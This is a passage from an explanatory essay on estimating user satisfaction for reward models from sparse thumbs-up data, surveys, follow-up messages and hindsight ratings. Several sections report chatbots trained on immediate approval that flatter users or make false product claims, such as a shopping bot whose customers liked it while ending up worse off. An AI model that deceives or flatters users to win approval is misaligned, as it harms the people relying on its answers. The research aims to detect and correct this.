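| Satisfied users vote more readily | 60% | 4% | 1% | None |
| Everyone votes equally readily and honestly | 86% | 2.8% | 2.8% | None |
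| Some dissatisfied users vote politely | 60% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 64% |

A correction that assumes a 64% error rate gives the right answer if the third explanation is true, but if the second is true, it wrongly lowers the satisfaction estimate from 86% to 60%. The company needs outside information to tell which of the two is true.

CausalRM's reported safety gains, 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, are larger than ImplicitRM's, but the size of such gains depends heavily on the comparison model. If the score is again the share of safe replies, it can't exceed 100%, so the model that CausalRM beat by 49.2% must have scored 67% or less. The naive reward models in the ImplicitRM tests produced policies that scored 77% and 81% on WildGuardMix, which left less room for improvement.

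### Information that would separate satisfaction from propensity

A company that knew the propensity e could divide the approval rate by it to get r. Companies rarely know e for chat, so they need another source of information.

One way to try to separate satisfaction from response rates is to change how readily users react without changing what they think of the answer. Suppose a company shows a larger heart button to a random half of its users, and approvals double, from 0.8% to 1.6% for the plain answer and from 2.4% to 4.8% for the flattering one. The experiment shows that the larger button doubled e, the share of satisfied users who react, for both answers, but it doesn't show the original value of e. The plain answer might have satisfied 80% of users, with e rising from 1% to 2%, or 40% of users, with e rising from 2% to 4%. The company learns only that satisfaction is at least as high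 as the highest approval rate it can produce, which is informative only if a change gets nearly every satisfied user to react.

A company could instead limit the propensity head's inputs, for example to the user's past voting habits. If propensity depended only on the user, comparing the same users' approval rates for different responses would rank the responses correctly. In the two-answer example, propensity also depends on tone, so the method would attribute the whole threefold difference in approvals to satisfaction.

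Complete labels for a sample of responses avoid these difficulties. If 400 randomly chosen users rated each answer and all of them replied honestly, the company would estimate satisfaction at about 80% for the plain answer and 60% for the flattering one, each to within 5 percentage points. It could then divide the approval rates by these figures to get the propensities. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise recommend targeted interventions in data collection because observational data has limits.

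*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the ImplicitRM work, takes this approach, treating feedback as users' true opinions with some labels flipped. For each response, μ is the probability that a positive appears as a negative, and ν is the probability that a negative appears as a positive. Pan, Yang and colleagues state that these rates are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone". In a log of approvals, a satisfied user who stays silent is a flipped positive, so μ is 1 − e and ν is 0. Their statement therefore applies to the propensities that ImplicitRM tries to learn without any complete labels.

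CleanRM sets aside 5% of the training data as trusted labels. A small network estimates μ and ν for each of the remaining responses, which gives a corrected label:

corrected label = (observed label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

For the plain answer, with μ = 0.99 and ν = 0, an approval becomes 100 and silence stays at 0. The average over all users is then 0.8, the correct value. Training adjusts the network until the corrected labels match the trusted labels of similar responses. Optimal transport measures the match by finding the pairing of the two sets with the smallest total difference in labels and content. The reward model then learns from a loss that uses the estimated rates. For a log of approvals, this loss is the same as the one Saito and colleagues derived for clicks.

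The simulated errors in these experiments did vary between responses, because Pan and colleagues set each label's chance of flipping using the predictions of a model trained on the true labels. On HelpSteer, CleanRM had an R² of 0.343, compared with 0.291 for the best of 20 other methods and −0.187 for the naive model. When they replaced the separate error rates with a single rate for all responses and both directions, R² fell to 0.100. Some of that fall may come from forcing μ and ν to be equal. Neither ImplicitRM nor CausalRM was among the 20 methods, and nobody outside the group that developed them appears to have tested either one.

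The errors again depended on predicted quality, not style, and were much rarer than missing approvals. When Pan and colleagues varied the error rate, they tried values between 5% and 20%, while in the two-answer example 96% to 99% of satisfied users leave no feedback. They also didn't report how well a model performs with the trusted labels alone. With so few approvals, those labels might provide most of the useful information.

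Methods that discard suspicious labels may do worse on this kind of data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets training ignore labels that disagree with those of similar responses. It estimates that 1.4% to 6.1% of labels are wrong in the three datasets that ImplicitRM used, and dropping a small number of outliers is reasonable there. But in a log where one satisfied user in a hundred reacts, approvals are the outliers, so the same rule would tend to discard them and keep the cases where users didn't react.

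Who supplies the trusted labels also affects what the reward model learns. *CleanRM* suggests expert audits or repeated annotation. The man who asked about the 8K television was satisfied with a false answer that experts would have caught. A model calibrated to experts' labels would estimate their judgments instead of users' satisfaction. For questions that users can't check themselves, those judgments may be a closer measure of whether an answer benefits them.

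## Collecting feedback from users who would have stayed silent

When a company can't tell from its logs how much of the feedback reflects satisfaction and how much reflects users' readiness to react, it can change what it collects. It can ask people who would not have volunteered an opinion, or look for signs of their opinion in what they write next. For mistakes that users don't notice, it has to wait for the outcome or check the answer some other way.

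### How far the silent users could move the estimate

In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, 28 users pressed thumbs-up, 3 pressed thumbs-down and 969 did nothing. Assuming that the voters were honest, the satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 2.8%, if all the silent users were dissatisfied, to 99.7%, if they were all satisfied.

Horowitz and Manski (1995) pointed out that missing survey answers usually prevent an exact estimate unless the analyst makes an untestable assumption, but still allow bounds. For a yes-or-no question, these are

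- lowest possible share = satisfied answers / people asked
- highest possible share = (satisfied answers + missing answers) / people asked

The distance between the bounds is the share of answers that are missing, here 96.9%.

### Asking a random sample

Suppose the company picks 1,000 responses at random and asks each user whether the response was satisfactory. If 600 answer and 420 of them are satisfied, the bounds narrow to 42% and 82%. If whether users answer is unrelated to whether they are satisfied, the estimate is 70%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points.

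Even without that assumption, the company can conclude that the votes in its log overstate satisfaction. Approvals made up 90% of those votes, but satisfaction can't be higher than 82%, or about 84% after allowing for sampling error.

The sample can also calibrate the much larger log. Dividing the approval rate of 2.8% by the share of satisfied users gives e, the chance that a satisfied user presses thumbs-up. Dividing the disapproval rate of 0.3% by the share of dissatisfied users gives d, the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs-down.

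| Satisfaction, from the sample | e | d | e / d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (lower bound) | 6.7% | 0.5% | 12.9 |
| 70% (estimate) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 82% (upper bound) | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0 |

Using the middle row, the company would count each thumbs-up 25 times and each thumbs-down 100 times, so 28 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down would become 700 and 300. These weights correct the overall balance but not differences between styles. Correcting those requires a sample for each style.

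Response rates of 60% are rare in consumer products. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google studied a large recommender system that showed satisfaction surveys uniformly to all users. About 2% responded. If 20 people out of 1,000 answer and 14 are satisfied, the bounds on the share of satisfied users are 1.4% and 99.4%, hardly better than those from thumbs ratings. Satisfied users in the study also answered more often than dissatisfied ones. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that non-response bias remains as long as answering is optional.

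A low response rate also means the company has to survey more users. It needs about 80 answers on each style to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% satisfaction at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference between 98% and 96%, it needs about 1,140 answers on each, which means asking 57,000 users per style if 2% respond.

Christakopoulou and colleagues also trained their satisfaction model to predict whether each user would answer a survey, and gave more weight to answers from people who seemed unlikely to respond. This reduced prediction errors for those people without increasing them for the rest. In a live test, recommendations based on the weighted model led to fewer unsatisfying experiences. But the researchers could measure prediction errors only on answered surveys. Weights based on the user, the item and the context also don't correct for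 any tendency of satisfied users to answer more often when those factors are equal.

TikTok uses surveys mainly to collect the negative feedback that users rarely give through its buttons. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe one survey that asks whether people liked a recent video and another that asks whether a video was inappropriate, and why. They too weighted answers by the predicted chance of a reply. A user's record of answering earlier surveys was one of the most useful predictors. After launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Because these figures come from buttons, they suggest that the gain extended beyond the survey, although reports and dislikes are also voluntary.

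### Filling in the missing answers

A company can also predict the missing answers instead of weighting the ones it has. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a bot that asked users whether they had solved their problem, a question most of them ignored. The developers trained a model on the answers they did get and used it to predict the rest from signals such as whether the user had clicked "None of the above". The bot did better on held-out data when trained with the predicted answers than when trained on the real answers alone. The developers acknowledge that they don't know whether the missing answers would resemble the ones they have.

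Behaviour is an unreliable guide to satisfaction. Someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a page linked from an AI overview, the generated summary above a search engine's results, may have found the overview inadequate, or may have liked it so much that they wanted to read further. For *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 6,589 ratings from about 5,400 users through a pop-up question that a search engine placed under its overviews. They had a language model interpret each action in the light of the query and the page before predicting a rating, and this worked better than the older methods they compared it with. However, every rating still came from a person who chose to answer the pop-up.

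*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) takes a more careful approach that uses a language model to read the conversations without requiring anyone to trust its verdicts. Suppose a log of 100,000 responses has the same voting rates as before, and the model judges whether each conversation went well.

| Users | Responses | Conversations judged to have gone well |
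|---|---|---|
| Pressed thumbs-up | 2,800 | 80% |
| Pressed thumbs-down | 300 | 40% |
| Did not vote | 96,900 | 67.7% |

The language model is often wrong, since it approves of 40% of the conversations that users disliked. But the votes reveal how often it is wrong. If the silent users are a mixture of satisfied people, whose conversations look good 80% of the time, and dissatisfied people, whose conversations look good 40% of the time, the satisfied share x must solve

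0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.677

This gives 69% for the silent users and 70% for everyone. The verdicts supply the additional information that the vote counts lack.

The calculation assumes that, among equally satisfied users, the language model's verdict doesn't predict who votes. A warm tone could violate this assumption by making the language model's verdict more favorable and also encouraging people to press thumbs-up. A company can guard against that by doing the calculation separately for warm and plain answers, which would also give it a satisfaction rate for each style. Chen and colleagues recommend asking the language model about correctness and task completion and keeping clues about the user's personality out of its verdict. They also show how to widen the result into a range if the assumption holds only approximately.

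In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, the method's ranges were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds. A reduction of that size would shrink the 42–82% range to about 4 points. But the method needs some votes from dissatisfied users, so it doesn't work on a log that contains only hearts.

Linking an opinion to a conversation reduces the user's privacy. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a survey in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that asks how a session is going and stores only the rating. A separate question asks for permission to upload the transcript. Anthropic says it trains on neither, and users can turn the survey off. Ratings stored without the conversation can track overall satisfaction, but they can't be used to train a reward model to predict which answers people liked. A company that trained only on transcripts people agreed to share would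 have a new selection problem.

### Side-by-side comparisons

A company can also show randomly selected users two answers to their prompt and ask which is better. Visitors to Chatbot Arena make such choices, but as Liu and colleagues note, they come to the site to evaluate models. Randomly selecting users of an ordinary product would reach people who are using it for their own work.

When a user chooses between two answers, the choice also counts against the rejected answer, so the company gets as many negatives as positives. The user also decides only once whether to respond to the pair. Someone prompted to respond by a flattering answer also sees the plain one and can choose it just as easily.

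Some people will skip the question, and their preferences may differ from those of the people who answer. Suppose 100 users see the plain and flattering answers, and 60 prefer the plain one. If 30% of them vote and 60% of the other 40 do, the flattering answer wins by 24 votes to 18. The company can be certain which answer the majority prefers only if more than half of all the people shown the pair pick the same one.

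A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer was good, unless the company adds a "both are bad" button. It doesn't prevent misleading approval either, as the preference for agreement on Chatbot Arena showed. Users also have to read two answers instead of one, which limits how often a company can ask for a comparison.

### Complaints and corrections in follow-up messages

Users who never click a feedback button may still write "that's wrong, try again". To find out how common this is, Liu and colleagues labelled each user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of chats from Chatbot Arena. They counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out.

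| Position of the user's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

These rates are far above the 18% that Peng and colleagues found in WildChat. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since Peng and colleagues counted only explicit opinions. The samples matter too, because Liu and colleagues used only 34 WildChat conversations and took their LMSYS conversations from an earlier study that had selected them for containing feedback. Both groups found far more criticism than praise.

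Finding the feedback automatically is harder. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected 36% of the feedback messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Praise can also be a poor guide to quality. Liu and colleagues found that users in both collections sometimes praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

They then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to prompts that had drawn a complaint, either from scratch or using the complaint, and they trained two small models to imitate these answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to random prompts, and used KTO to reward responses that drew praise and penalise those that drew complaints. They scored the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests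 from real users. The table gives the results for training on WildChat; higher is better.

| Training | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna 7B, WildBench | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
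| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints gave the best scores on the short questions but did worse than the other new answers on the long ones. With LMSYS data, using complaints helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the complaints to guess at unstated wishes. If a user asks for a plot and then for a label on the y-axis, the new answer includes the label, and the model learns to give that answer to the original request, which didn't mention one. Guessing may help with a short, vague question, but WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, so additions may only make the answer follow the instructions less closely. A further test supports this explanation.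 When a reward model was given only the original LMSYS prompt, it scored the answer written with the complaint in view higher than the one written from scratch 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure was 48%.

Peng and colleagues had more success by using users' next messages to train a reward model. They sorted the messages into five levels, from rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded the ambiguous middle level, leaving about 186,000 examples. To make up for the shortage of praise, they counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. Their larger model scored 69.7% on a test of how well reward models disregard superficial style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional models. On a more general test, it scored 86.0%, below the best conventional model's 95.1%. Complaints may help counter misleading approval when users can see that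 a polished answer is wrong.

The results depended on a few labels. Peng and colleagues found roughly 572 complaints about justified refusals and relabelled them. Without this step, their smaller model's accuracy at preferring a correct refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores the user's next message by keywords such as "redo" and "thanks", and treats carrying on without complaint as a mildly good sign. This avoids the naive reward model's mistake of counting silence as failure, but it also gives credit when a user carries on because they haven't noticed an error. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on users' written feedback together with their long-term conversation history, and reports clear improvements over strong baselines in serving individual users. It proposes that future deployed models learn continually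 from their own conversations.

Reading messages doesn't interrupt users, and the company only has to wait for the next message. The main drawback is privacy, because people write corrections to get a better answer and may not expect the company to train on them. The method also misses anyone who leaves without sending another message.

### Ratings given after the outcome

None of these methods would have caught the false answer about the 8K television, because the customer was pleased with it. Liang and colleagues propose asking for the rating after the customer has seen how the choice turned out. Real outcomes take time, so the researchers simulated them with a language model playing the customer. The model chose a product, was told whether the product met the customer's requirement, and then judged which of two conversations had been better. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons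 for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B trained by reinforcement learning. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and benefit is the purchase score described at the start.

| Training | Satisfaction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
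| Ratings after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that nearly everyone liked but that left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Even a weak simulator corrected most of this problem. Liang and colleagues explain that a simulator can model the world inaccurately without rewarding deception, as long as it doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence of what the product is like.

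They also tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about products whose features they could not see, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, then rated it again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
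|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The researchers could distinguish a harmful chatbot from a useful one using the second ratings but not the first, at least in a shop where they knew every product's features. Participants were also spending imaginary money to meet someone else's requirements. Those who bought nothing learned nothing new before the second rating, so they would not have known to mark down a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

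It is much less clear how to simulate the result of confronting a sister or leaving a job. If the simulator and the chatbot both overestimate how well such decisions turn out, training will reinforce the chatbot's error. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation is not enough for long, complicated chains of consequences.

Waiting for real outcomes avoids that problem but delays the rating. In their theory, later consequences count for less, by a factor γ per time step, and a rating after N steps can miss up to γ^(N+1) of the total weight. If γ is 0.9 per week, an immediate rating can miss up to 90%, a rating after ten weeks up to 31%, and one after thirty weeks up to 4%. By then the company may have replaced the chatbot several times, and it would have to keep a record connecting the person, the advice and the decision. Hindsight can correct misleading approval, but many users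 won't answer a voluntary follow-up question, just as many don't press a thumbs button, and those who took bad advice may have left.

### Rewards for accuracy

A program can check some claims without asking the user. For example, it can look up the television's resolution in the manufacturer's specifications and penalise the chatbot if it got this wrong. OpenAI's use of a sycophancy score in training GPT-5 follows the same principle.

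The penalty must outweigh the approval that a pleasing falsehood gets. Suppose 95% of customers like the false answer and 50% like the true one, and the company uses the logarithm of satisfaction as its reward. The false answer's reward is higher by log(0.95 / 0.50), or about 0.64, so the accuracy reward must favour the true answer by more than that.

An accuracy reward covers unrated conversations as well as rated ones and doesn't delay the user. It works for resolutions, dosages and code that a program can run. There is no specification to look up for a poem or a family quarrel, and a language model that grades the answer may add its own biases.

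### Costs and coverage

| Method | Missing responses | Misleading approval | Privacy | Interruption and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to a random sample | Helps if many people answer | No | Links an opinion to a conversation | One question; no delay |
| Votes plus a language model's verdicts | Helps if the verdicts don't predict who votes | No | Software reads silent users' conversations | None |
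| Side-by-side choice | Partly, since people can skip it | No | Links a choice to a prompt | A second answer to read; no delay |
| Follow-up messages | Partly, by adding complaints | Only for faults users notice | Uses messages written for another purpose | No interruption; a wait for the next message |
| Rating after a real outcome | Only if most people answer | Yes, if the outcome is visible | Keeps a record of the user's decision | A later question; days to months |
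| Rating after a simulated outcome | Avoided, because the ratings are simulated too | Yes, if the simulation is sound | Needs no live users | None for users |
| Accuracy reward | No, it doesn't measure satisfaction | Yes, for claims that can be checked | May send conversations to a checker | None for users |

A company could combine the first and fifth methods by asking the same random sample twice, once straight after the response and again some weeks later. A small sample could be enough to learn something useful. In the shopping study, which had about 100 participants for each chatbot, the average rating fell by more than a point for one chatbot and stayed level for the other. If the company saw a fall of that size in a live product, it would have a warning that its immediate ratings were rewarding the wrong answers, even if it could not yet tell which ones.
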